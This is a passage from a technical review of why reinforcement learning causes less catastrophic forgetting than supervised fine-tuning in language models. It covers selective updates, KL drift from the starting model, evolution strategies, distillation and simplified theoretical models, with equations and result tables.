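The real difference is probably smaller than the measured one. SFT used ten times GRPO's learning rate, and GRPO learned much less on some tasks. On questions about pathology images, for example, GRPO reached 41.3% and SFT reached 62.2%. Each result also comes from a single run.

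Lai and colleagues argue that RL protects old skills because its updates are selective. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question whose sampled answers all earn the same reward. SFT always trains the model towards the given answer, even if the model has already mastered the question or has no chance of solving it.

Both of the other teams reject the explanation, though they interpret it differently. Chen and colleagues take it to be about a particular advantage estimate, and point out that REINFORCE causes little forgetting without one. Shenfeld and colleagues interpret it as a claim about learning from wrong answers, which the results of 1–0 Reinforce contradict.

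These replies work against the narrow claims, but not against the idea of selective updates. Let $R(y)$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p$ be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. If the model trains only on its own right answers, the average update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla p = p(1-p)\,\big(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

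where $g_{\text{right}}$ and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average gradients of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over right and wrong answers. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the update small when the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. So RL is selective on average even without negative weights. Subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, makes the update less noisy but doesn't change its average direction. Dividing by the standard deviation only changes how much each question counts. It is therefore not very surprising that GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce forget about equally little.

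On this reading, fresh answers and selective updates are largely the same explanation. Lai and colleagues come close to saying so in a 2026 revision, which argues that on-policy data help by keeping training within the model's competence. But Self-SFT discards every question the model failed five times and still does a lot of damage, so staying within the model's competence isn't enough. Self-SFT lacks updates that fade as the model masters a question, because training on a fixed answer keeps changing the model until it gives that exact wording a probability of one.

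An experiment by Lai and colleagues also raises doubts about the role of hard questions. They removed the questions that the model never solved in a few attempts and trained GRPO on the rest, about half the data. Forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If those questions had contributed only noise, removing them should not have made things worse. (In a smaller test with two tasks, the filtered data did cause less forgetting than a random sample of the same size, 0.3 points against 0.8.)

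RL sometimes failed in the same experiments. ReMax, an algorithm that compares each sampled answer with the model's most likely one, lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 12.1 points when the prompt asked for reasoning but raised it by 1.0 when the prompt asked for a direct answer. Without the KL penalty, GRPO became unstable on the later tasks and needed several restarts. It kept its accuracy on the seven tasks but lost 12.4 points on a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, again only when the prompt asked for reasoning.

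### Learning from a reward without gradients

Perhaps the reward itself protects old skills, since it asks only for a right answer and leaves the wording to the model. Evolution strategies make it possible to test this, because they use the same kind of reward as GRPO in a very different way. At each step, the algorithm makes $N$ copies of the model, adds different random noise $\epsilon_i$ to all the weights of each copy, and scores the copies on the training questions. It then moves the weights towards the noise that gave better scores:

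$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Here $Z_i$ is the copy's reward, normalised across the copies in the same way that GRPO normalises rewards across answers, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The method needs no gradients, which saves a lot of memory.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 200 Countdown puzzles using either evolution strategies or GRPO. Evolution strategies scored 53.0% on Countdown and GRPO scored 56.4%. But accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a short text, fell by about 10% from its best level with evolution strategies and stayed stable with GRPO. With evolution strategies, HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after about 200 steps, when the Countdown score had almost stopped rising. The evidence on forgetting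 comes from one model and one older task, and a small KL penalty helped GRPO.

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) removed the penalty and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on four tasks in turn. With evolution strategies, the MMLU score fell at every stage, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while with GRPO it ended at 78.3%. But the IFEval score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Training for 300 steps per task sharply reduced accuracy on the earlier tasks, while training for 100 steps kept it comparatively stable.

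The probable cause is noise. Most directions in which the weights can move have almost no effect on the reward, so nothing corrects a random step in one of them, and such steps accumulate. For a model with $d$ weights, Hoy and colleagues predict an average squared distance from the starting weights of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

after $T$ steps. With their settings ($\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$ and about 4 billion weights), this gives a distance of about 87 after 100 steps. They measured 87.3, against 1.0 for GRPO. A change that makes no difference to Countdown can still matter for general knowledge, and a reward for Countdown can't prevent it.

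But moving the weights a long way doesn't necessarily cause forgetting. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that other abilities mostly survived under suitable settings, and attributed the earlier losses to overfitting to a small training set. Overfitting may explain the losses after training on the 200 Countdown puzzles, but it fits the MMLU losses less well, because Hoy and colleagues saw no overfitting when they trained on each of their tasks separately. In either case, rewarding right answers is not enough to protect other skills.

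### Own text with another model's guidance

Training on the model's own text may not be enough to protect unrelated skills either. In ordinary comparisons, SFT and RL differ both in the text the model trains on and in the signal it receives about that text. Distillation can separate these two factors, because a student model learns to match a teacher's full next-token distribution on text that can come from either model.

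Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, used this method to train Llama 3.2 1B on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, with teachers of 8 billion parameters. They varied the source of the text, the order of the KL divergence and the learning rate separately, and ran every combination three times. Training on the student's own text did not consistently reduce forgetting. At the lower learning rate, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. At the higher rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a closer look at Countdown, the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting than the student's in nearly every matched comparison.

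Distillation can damage unrelated skills even when the student trains on text it wrote itself. This is the strongest evidence against the simple claim that training on a model's own samples protects its other skills, but it doesn't contradict the RL results. In distillation, the student has to match the teacher even on its own text. RL only makes some of the model's own answers more likely than others, so the target stays close to what the model already does. The protection may come from that nearby target, which fresh samples provide in RL but not in distillation.

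A smaller experiment suggests that training on the student's own text matters more. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a model damaged by harsh SFT as the teacher. The student, trained on its own text, kept 95% of its performance on other tasks, while the teacher had kept only 83%. The text was not the only difference between them, because the student learned from the teacher's guidance instead of the original SFT answers. But their outputs had moved almost equally far from the starting model's, by a measure other than KL divergence, which is some evidence against any theory that explains forgetting by distance alone.

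## Is distance from the starting model the cause?

RL usually leaves a model closer to its starting point than SFT does, and it usually does less damage to other skills. Shenfeld and colleagues propose that the smaller distance explains the smaller damage. They claim that forgetting depends on how far the model moves, measured only on prompts from the new task, and that the relationship is the same whatever the training algorithm. The claim is surprising because the measurement doesn't involve the old skills. If it holds, a developer could use only the new task's prompts to estimate the damage to skills nobody has tested.

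Distance from the starting model would also explain the advantage of training on a model's own answers. On the chemistry task, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, which train on the model's own answers, reached the same accuracy as SFT and SimPO with much less drift. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that RL finds the correct solution nearest to the starting model.

### A task with many correct answers

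RL on a language model takes too much compute to run hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared drift with other possible predictors in a much smaller setting, ParityMNIST. It uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but the network only has to give a label with the right parity. For a picture of a 4, any of the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 is correct. Similarly, two language models can answer every question correctly and still write very different answers.

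The network is small, with three layers and ten outputs. Its input is the image plus one extra number, which is +1 for a digit and −1 for a picture of clothing from another collection, FashionMNIST. Recognising clothing is the old skill. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the network on 500 images from each collection. Each digit gets a random label of the right parity, so the network learns to spread its probability over all five correct labels.
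2. Fine-tune it on digits alone. GRPO, with or without a KL penalty, rewards any label of the right parity. One version of SFT labels every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another picks from 0 and 4 for even digits and from 1 and 5 for odd ones. A third version uses labels chosen to keep drift low.
3. Measure the drift on digits and the loss of accuracy on clothing.

The choice of labels has a large effect on drift. Suppose the starting network, given an even digit, assigns each even label a probability of 0.19 and each odd label 0.01. Fine-tuning then raises the total for even labels from 95% to 99.5%, which makes the network equally good at the task in each of the following three cases. If the five even labels stay equal, at 0.199 each, the drift is 0.07 nats. If nearly all the probability goes to 0 and every other label gets 0.001, the drift is 3.8 nats. If 0 and 4 share it equally,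 the drift is 2.7 nats.

The team tested 15 learning rates and several checkpoints from each run, which gave about 500 results for each method. When they plotted forgetting against drift, the results from RL and SFT fell on one curve. The two arbitrary SFT labellings fell on it too, even though they gave different trade-offs between the new task and the old one.

The table shows how well a quadratic curve in each measure fits the forgetting. An $R^2$ of 1 means the curve accounts for all the variation in forgetting, and 0 means it accounts for none.

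| Change from the starting network | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Drift: KL(start, tuned) on digits | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned, start) on digits | 0.93 |
| Output probabilities, total variation | 0.80 |
| Output probabilities, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |
| Weights, L2 distance weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Hidden activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |
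| Hidden activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |

(Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Fisher information measures how strongly the weights affect the network's predictions, in this case on the old task.)

Drift from the starting model and forgetting both tend to grow during training, which alone would produce some correlation between them. But the weights also move further with more training, and their movement predicts forgetting much less well. KL divergence fits forgetting almost equally well in either direction.

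Shenfeld and colleagues also found that individual training steps that caused more drift on digits tended to point closer to the direction that increases the network's error on clothing.

### Training on the nearest correct labels

Even a near-perfect correlation doesn't show that drift causes forgetting, because a poor choice of labels might cause both. The strongest test therefore uses SFT with the correct labels that keep drift as low as possible. If $R(y)$ is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, these labels come from

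$$q^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,R(y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,R(y')}.$$

This is the starting network's own distribution with the wrong labels removed and the rest scaled up to sum to one. (Strictly, the drift is infinite if the tuned network completely rules out a label the starting network sometimes gives. But $q^*$ is the limit of the best distributions as the probability of a wrong label shrinks to zero.)

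SFT on these labels forgot less than RL and gave the best trade-off of any method. In another test, SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's own trade-off. So in this setting, SFT with suitable labels does at least as well as RL.

This is good evidence that nearby targets prevent damage, but weaker evidence that they do so by reducing drift. A network that already gives the right probabilities to the correct labels needs little change of any kind, so nearby targets probably reduce changes in the weights and hidden activations as well as drift.

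The same recipe works for language models: sampling answers from the starting model and discarding the wrong ones draws from $q^*$. Chen and colleagues produced the data for Self-SFT this way, but Self-SFT did a lot of damage. The results probably differ because Self-SFT's training data contain much less information about the target distribution. ParityMNIST has ten possible labels, and many similar images together show the network how to spread its probability among them. A language model has an enormous number of possible answers, and the few in Self-SFT's training data reveal very little of $q^*$. After Self-SFT on Countdown, one model had drifted about 800 nats and another about 900. The damage is therefore compatible with the drift theory, but Self-SFT shows that a nearby target does not guarantee a small drift.

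### Mixed results in language models

In Shenfeld and colleagues' language models, the fit is weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. They attribute the scatter to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the errors of the fitted curve average zero. But the errors of any ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so a zero average can't rule out real differences between tasks or methods.

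Some later work also finds more forgetting in models that drift further from the starting model. In *GFT* (2026), SFT caused the most drift and the most forgetting, while GRPO stayed close to the starting model and kept most of its skills. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models were trained for safety and then fine-tuned on GSM8K, and their safety and helpfulness scores fell as drift per token grew. Larger models kept higher scores, so the relationship between drift and scores seems to depend on model size.

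Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. They estimated drift from 100 examples of each target task for the two smallest models they compared. The table lists each drop in percentage points alongside the drift in nats.

| Model | Trained on | Self-SFT: drop / drift | SFT: drop / drift | GRPO: drop / drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
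| | MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| | Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| | MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| | Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

Across all 18 results, the correlation between drift and drop is 0.52, so a straight line accounts for only about 27% of the variation. Much of this weakness comes from combining the tasks, because Countdown produces far more drift than the other two but not correspondingly more forgetting. Within each task, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown.

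Those higher figures are due in large part to GRPO, which had low drift and low forgetting every time. The two SFT variants fit the theory less well. In four of the six comparisons between them, the variant with more drift did less damage. Some of these reversals are small enough to be noise, but after training on Countdown, Qwen lost 10 points less with Self-SFT than with SFT, even though it drifted slightly further with Self-SFT.

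Answer length could explain part of the difference between tasks, because drifts of hundreds of nats are almost certainly sums of the KL at every token in an answer. A change of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 5 nats in a 50-token answer and 50 nats in a 500-token one. But length is unlikely to explain everything, since Qwen lost 14 points on other tasks with a drift of 3.0 on MMLU, while Llama lost none with a drift of 70.6 on Countdown.

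In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught new facts to two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using either 5,000 invented news stories or about 3,200 biomedical texts. For each model, they correlated the KL per token from the starting model, measured on the training documents, with the drops in score on IFEval and a hard subset of MATH. All four correlations were positive for the news stories (0.22 to 0.54), but three of the four were negative for the biomedical texts (−0.55 to 0.39).

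These figures are weak evidence for or against the theory. Each correlation rests on six trained models, so only a correlation beyond about ±0.81 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The biomedical texts also did less damage, leaving less variation to explain. For example, ordinary fine-tuning on them did not lower the Llama model's IFEval score. The KL here also differs somewhat from drift, because it compares the models' predictions on documents that someone else wrote, whereas drift is an average over answers that the starting model would write.

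The results of Abdi and colleagues conflict with the theory more directly. In their experiment with evolution strategies, accuracy on HellaSwag fell as the KL from the starting model grew. With GRPO, accuracy stayed stable over a broader range of KL. It isn't clear whether they measured this KL on the new task or the old one, but either way, the two algorithms don't share a curve. (The GRPO runs had a small KL penalty. This could limit how far the model moved, but not explain why a given distance did less damage.)

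In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions. They report that the RL model moved further from the starting model than the SFT model did but forgot less, which is the opposite of the expected ranking. They measured KL on the old tasks, so the result challenges the more natural idea that larger changes on those tasks mean larger losses there, but it doesn't test the claim about new prompts. Their RL training also began from the SFT model, not the original one, and they don't give the KL values.

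### Why new prompts can be misleading

When forgetting means a rise in prediction error, a larger change on old prompts does mean a larger loss, under one condition. Suppose the starting model's probabilities $p_{\text{start}}$ match the true frequencies of answers in the old data. The usual training loss is the average of $-\log p$, so the rise in loss after fine-tuning is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{start}}}\big[\log p_{\text{start}}(y) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{start}},p_{\text{tuned}}).$$

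*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) uses this identity to define forgetting on a task the model has fully learned. In this case, KL on old prompts is equal to forgetting, rather than just a predictor of it.

The link with accuracy is looser. Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, prove that for any score between 0 and 1, such as accuracy,

$$|\text{change in score}| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}},$$

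where $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL between the models before and after training, over whole answers to the old task's prompts. If it is 0.02 nats, accuracy can't change by more than 10 points. At 2 nats, the limit is 100 points, so the bound is useless from there on. In a 500-token answer, that is only 0.004 nats per token.

The bound is also only an upper limit. A model can word all its answers differently, which produces a large KL, without getting more of them wrong. This could explain how the RL model of Rojas Nunez and colleagues moved further from the starting model but forgot less.

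For KL on new prompts, there is no such limit. ParityMNIST provides an example because it has an extra input that is +1 for digits and −1 for clothing. A hidden unit can have a weight on this input and a bias, a constant that it always adds. If the bias increases by $d$ and the weight decreases by $d$, the changes cancel for digits, so every digit prediction stays the same and the drift is zero. For clothing, the changes add up to $2d$, which can ruin the old skill if $d$ is large enough.

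Gradient training on digits wouldn't make this change. Because the extra input is always +1 for digits, the bias and the weight on that input get the same gradient. If both change by $d$, the effect on the unit is $2d$ for digits and zero for clothing. Damage to the old skill has to come through other weights that both tasks use, such as those on the pixels. So drift can predict forgetting in ParityMNIST because of the particular changes that gradient training makes, even though a small drift doesn't by itself guarantee that little is forgotten.

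The random noise in evolution strategies also changes weights that matter only for old tasks, which may be why these methods don't follow the same curve as GRPO. Hoy and colleagues measured how each training step changed a model's answers on every task in their sequence. With one exception, evolution strategies changed its answers on tasks it wasn't being trained on more than GRPO did.

Hossen and colleagues express the connection between new and old prompts as a single number. For a small change $\delta$ in the trained parameters, the KL on a set of prompts is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\,\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for those prompts. The two KLs are then related by

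$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}} \approx c\;\mathrm{KL}_{\text{new}}, \qquad c = \frac{\delta^\top F_{\text{old}}\,\delta}{\delta^\top F_{\text{new}}\,\delta}.$$

Here, $c$ is an upper limit on this ratio. Nobody knows $c$ before training, and it can be large when the tasks are unrelated. In the example with the bias, it is infinite.

This helps to reconcile the results, because drift can predict forgetting well if $c$ stays roughly constant across the models being compared. That is plausible in ParityMNIST, which uses one network, one new task, one old task and gradient training throughout. It is much less plausible when results from IFEval, MMLU and Countdown are combined, or when gradient training is compared with random noise. The approximation also holds only for small changes, which may be why the Fisher-weighted distance in ParityMNIST predicted forgetting poorly even though it used the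 old task's inputs.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses its own version of the bound to argue similarly that KL on the new task can be used as a proxy for KL on old tasks only when the tasks are close enough.

But the harm also depends on how close a task is to the training data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, studied self-distillation, in which a model given extra information, such as a solution, acts as the teacher for its own answers. They found that self-distillation caused more drift from the starting model and more forgetting than GRPO, but the losses were concentrated in tasks at an intermediate distance from the training data. Very similar and very different tasks mostly improved. After one run of training on mathematics, the score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 62.9% to 58.7%,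 while a coding score rose from 46.7% to 48.5%. Both scores come from the same tuned model, so no single measure of its drift on the new task could predict both changes.

### Reducing drift with a penalty

If drift on new prompts causes forgetting, penalising that drift during training should protect the old skills, but results so far are not encouraging. GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most of Chen and colleagues' runs, though there was little forgetting for it to prevent. Luo and colleagues tested the penalty on a sequence of tasks involving images and text, where GRPO did cause forgetting. The penalty did not reduce the forgetting and made the new tasks harder to learn.

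In SFT, where drift is usually larger, the effect varied from model to model. Padmanabhan and colleagues added a fairly strong KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning on the news stories:

- In Qwen 2.5 3B, it cut the loss on MATH from 13.4 points to 1.1, but also cut the gain on questions about the news from 18.2 points to 10.9.
- In Qwen 2.5 7B, the loss on MATH shrank only from 25.4 points to 22.3, with almost no change in what the model learned.
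- In Llama 3.1 8B, the loss on IFEval grew from 17.1 points to 20.4.

These results don't settle whether drift contributes to the damage, because Padmanabhan and colleagues don't report how much the penalty reduced drift in each model. Where the penalty did protect old skills, it may have done so simply by making the model learn less.

A KL penalty on old prompts is better justified than one on new-task prompts, because the KL on old prompts directly limits how much accuracy the model can lose on them. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a KL penalty measured on old data, or on text generated by the starting model, led to the least forgetting of the methods compared. Drift on the new task is easier to measure, but is mainly useful as a warning sign when comparing similar training runs on the same task.

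## What do simplified mathematical models explain?

If drift causes forgetting, we still need to explain why RL drifts less than SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues derive a reason from a case that can be worked out by hand, in which a single question has a fixed list of possible answers, each right or wrong.

### Keeping only the right answers

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and three right ones with probabilities 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. If a developer samples many answers and discards the wrong ones, the three right answers make up 75%, 22.5% and 2.5% of what remains. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this filtered distribution is the closest to the model's current distribution of all those that give only right answers.

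The proof is short. Let $p$ be the current distribution, $p_{\text{right}}$ the filtered one, and $q$ any distribution that contains only right answers. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q, p_{\text{right}}) - \ln P(\text{right}),$$

where $P(\text{right})$ is the model's current chance of being right, here 0.4. The last term is the same for every $q$, and the first is zero only if $q$ is the filtered distribution. Filtering therefore moves the model by −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats, which is the least that perfect accuracy can cost. Copying a teacher who always gives the last answer also leads to perfect accuracy, but it moves the model by −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats.

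A teacher who always gives the model's most probable right answer would move the model by only 1.2 nats, so in this setting it matters little who wrote the answers if the model would often have given them itself. Filtering can still move the model far. If the model is right only once in 1,000 attempts, even the closest distribution that is always right is 6.9 nats away.

RL takes many small steps, and Shenfeld and colleagues treat it as a repetition of two operations:

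1. Filter the current model's answers, keeping the right ones.
2. Fit the model to the filtered distribution as closely as it can.

Under certain conditions, they prove, this process converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi\,\in\,P^*\cap\,\Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $P^*$ is the set of distributions that are always right, and $\Pi$ is the set that the model can represent. In words, RL finds the perfect solution nearest to where it started, even without a KL penalty.

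The theorem requires $\Pi$ to be an exponential family, which roughly means that the logarithm of each probability is linear in the model's parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't satisfy this. The proof also assumes that every distribution in $\Pi$ gives every answer some probability, and that at least one gives wrong answers zero probability. These last two assumptions contradict each other if any wrong answers exist, so the theorem can only describe a limit that training approaches.

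The second operation, fitting the model to the filtered distribution, is a bigger problem for the proof. The proof requires the model to complete each fit, or to fall short by a finite total amount over all the rounds. Ordinary policy-gradient training takes only one small step towards the filtered distribution before filtering again. In the example with four answers, suppose the model has one adjustable score per answer. The average gradient raises each right answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely right answer's lead over the others grows. When accuracy reaches 97%, the three right answers have probabilities of about 91%, 5.5% and 0.5%. If training continues indefinitely, the first answer's probability approaches 100%, which puts the model 1.2 nats from its start instead of 0.92.

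So even in this small case, plain policy gradient misses the nearest solution. But it ends up far closer than a copy of the teacher who always gives the last answer, and that is the part of the result that matters for forgetting. (The same tendency may matter more when the alternatives are whole reasoning strategies.)

The theorem also concerns minimising KL(tuned, start), while the best predictor of forgetting in ParityMNIST was drift, the KL in the opposite direction, KL(start, tuned). Both predicted forgetting almost equally well there, but a small value of one doesn't guarantee a small value of the other. If a model completely drops an answer it used to give 1% of the time, its drift is infinite, although KL(tuned, start) may be only 0.01.

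A bigger limitation is that the theorem covers only one question. It gives a reason why RL would drift less on the new task, but no reason why drift there would damage answers to other questions. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism for this damage.

### Old and new behaviour in competition

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) represents old and new skills as two parts of one probability distribution. Its simplified language model, here called the learner, produces old behaviour with probability $b$ and new behaviour with probability $1-b$. In the simplest version, the two behaviours never overlap, so every output belongs to one or the other.

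If SFT uses only new data, and the learner already has a perfect copy of the new behaviour, the remaining cost is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new data}, \text{learner}) = -\ln(1-b).$$

Suppose a learner puts probability $b$ on its old behaviour and the rest on a new behaviour that doesn't overlap with it. Its excess loss on the new data is $-\ln(1-b)$, which is 1.39 nats when $b$ is 0.75, 0.11 when $b$ is 0.1, and zero only when $b$ is zero. Training on the new data therefore removes any probability on the old behaviour, even if the learner has a perfect copy of that behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that $b$ falls to zero for any two distinct behaviours, whether or not they overlap.

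The fall in $b$ slows as the old behaviour becomes rare. If training adjusts the log-odds of $b$ by small gradient steps, the downward push on them equals $b$, so it shrinks as $b$ does. Falling from 50% to 10% takes about 10 units of training time (the step size multiplied by the number of steps), and falling further to 1% takes another 92. A short run can therefore leave much of the old behaviour in place, even though the objective would eventually remove all of it.

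Replay changes the final value of $b$ by adding old examples to the training data. If they make up a share $s$ of the data, the best value of $b$ is exactly $s$, so 5% of old data preserves a 5% share of old behaviour. Mixing old behaviour into the learner's output instead does not have the same effect. If a developer mixes in a fixed share, only that share survives, because training still removes the rest.

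For RL, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use a mode-seeking objective with a different target, which contains a share $\alpha$ of old behaviour. With perfect copies of both behaviours and no overlap, the cost is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{learner}, \text{target}) = b\ln\frac{b}{\alpha} + (1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-\alpha}.$$

This is zero when $b$ equals $\alpha$ and positive otherwise. The learner keeps its old behaviour because the target includes it by assumption.

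This result comes from the choice of target, not the order of the KL. With the same mixed target, the SFT loss is also lowest when $b = \alpha$. With only the new behaviour as its target, the mode-seeking objective is infinite unless $b = 0$. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* similarly notes in its review of this work that the comparison depends on the targets as well as the objectives.

RL on a new task probably does not have such a target. With a KL penalty, the target is the starting distribution with rewarded answers scaled up. Suppose the learner starts with 75% old behaviour, and new behaviour earns a reward of 1 while old behaviour earns 0. With a penalty strength of 0.05, which Chen and colleagues used for GRPO, the target's share of old behaviour is about six in a billion. Without a penalty, expected reward is highest when $b$ is zero. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove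 the same for a related objective that gives extra weight to high rewards. They also show that when the two behaviours overlap, a penalty that is too weak does not prevent the collapse.

Yet the language models that Shenfeld and colleagues trained without a penalty kept nearly all their old skills. The two-mode model doesn't explain this if old behaviour means answers that fail the new task. It makes more sense to treat old and new behaviour as answers to different prompts, but then they needn't compete, since a language model can answer each kind of prompt differently. The two-mode model has no prompts, so it can't represent this distinction. It better describes a language model that no longer responds differently to different kinds of prompt. This probably happened to the Llama model whose win rate in open-ended conversation fell to zero after SFT on Countdown.

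Old behaviour can also become distorted even if its share of the outputs stays the same. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan model the old and new behaviours as bell curves of the same shape. If the old curve is already in the right place, the mode-seeking objective can move it only through outputs that could have come from either curve. The upper bound on this effect shrinks roughly as $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the curves in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8.

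Random sampling can undo some of this protection. When $b$, the probability that a sample from the learner shows the old behaviour, is 1%, a batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of containing no old behaviour. An update on such a batch resembles one from new data alone. Replacing 5% of the samples with examples of the old behaviour cuts that chance to 2%. A developer can then reweight the samples to keep the average update the same, and no weight needs to exceed about 1.05.

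### One peak or two

The two-mode model comes from simulations that Chen and colleagues ran to find out why the mass-covering objective causes more forgetting. One might expect it to cause less, since it should spread probability over everything, including the old skills.

In this model, outputs are points on a line. The ideal result has 75% of its probability in a peak centred at −3, which stands for old knowledge, and 25% in a peak centred at 3.5, which stands for the new task. SFT trains on samples from the new peak alone, while RL trains on samples from the learner itself. Gain and drop measure how much the learner's overlap with each peak rises or falls, on a scale from 0 to 1.

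A learner with a single peak has to move that peak away from the old knowledge to learn the new task. When the gain on the new task reaches 0.9, the drop on the old knowledge is 0.64 for SFT and 0.70 for RL. SFT forgets less here, as intuition suggests, because it stretches the peak and keeps a little more of it over the old knowledge.

With two peaks, the order reverses and SFT forgets more than RL. SFT loses 0.12 on the old task for the same gain on the new one, while RL moves the second peak towards the new task and leaves the first largely unchanged. SFT also needs a learning rate 15 times RL's, because at RL's rate it forgets less but fails to learn the new task.

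The learner with two peaks starts with 75% of its probability near the old peak and 25% in a spare peak at 0.5. These are already the shares it needs at the end, so RL only has to move the spare peak by 3 units. When Chen and colleagues increased this distance to between 4 and 6, RL began to forget as well.

Chen and colleagues reasonably consider two peaks more realistic than one, because language models can produce many kinds of text. But they already knew that RL forgets less in language models, and the single-peak simulation gave the wrong answer. The two-peak result therefore shows that their explanation is possible, but gives little further reason to believe it. A better test would be to train language models on tasks increasingly far from what they can already do and check whether RL starts to forget, as it does in the simulation.

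### How a preferred wording can cause errors

SFT can also damage an old skill when the old and new tasks follow the same rule and every demonstration is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* proves this for a learner that gives one-token answers. Each answer has one of two meanings, such as yes or no, and each meaning has several wordings. Each prompt is a list of numbers called features, and the same feature determines the correct meaning in every task. Tasks differ in their prompts' other features and in which wordings their teachers use most often.

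The proof splits the learner's weights into meaning and style:

1. Each wording has its own weights. The learner multiplies them by the prompt's features, adds up the results to get a score, and answers with the highest-scoring wording.
2. The average of the weights for all wordings of "yes" gives a meaning score for yes. The same goes for no.
3. Subtracting that average from a wording's own weights leaves its style weights, which give it a style score.

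A wording's total score is its meaning score plus its style score. The learner therefore answers yes when

$$(m_{\text{yes}} - m_{\text{no}}) + (s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}}) > 0,$$

where $m$ is a meaning score and $s$ is the highest style score among that meaning's wordings. Suppose yes is correct, and the meaning scores are 1.0 for yes and 0.4 for no. Without style scores, the learner answers yes. If the best style scores are 0.2 for yes and 1.0 for no, the totals are 1.2 and 1.4, and the learner answers no. A favourite wording has overruled the correct meaning.

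SFT and RL push the meaning weights in the same direction for any given prompt and learner, though RL's step is smaller. They differ in what they do to style. RL gives every correct wording the same reward, so a learner that starts with no preference between wordings doesn't acquire one. SFT makes the teacher's favourite more likely, and in doing so ties it to features that are common in the new task's prompts. For a learner with no style preferences yet, the average change in a wording's style weights, leaving aside the feature that determines the correct meaning, is

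$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\rho - \frac{1}{M}\right)\mu,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\rho$ is how often the teacher uses this wording when its meaning is correct, $M$ is the number of wordings per meaning, and $\mu$ is the average new prompt.

For example, a teacher answering questions about invoices might always write "No" when the answer is no, but say yes in several ways. SFT would then link the word "No" to features typical of invoices. An old prompt that shares some of those features would raise the score of "No", even if the correct answer is yes.

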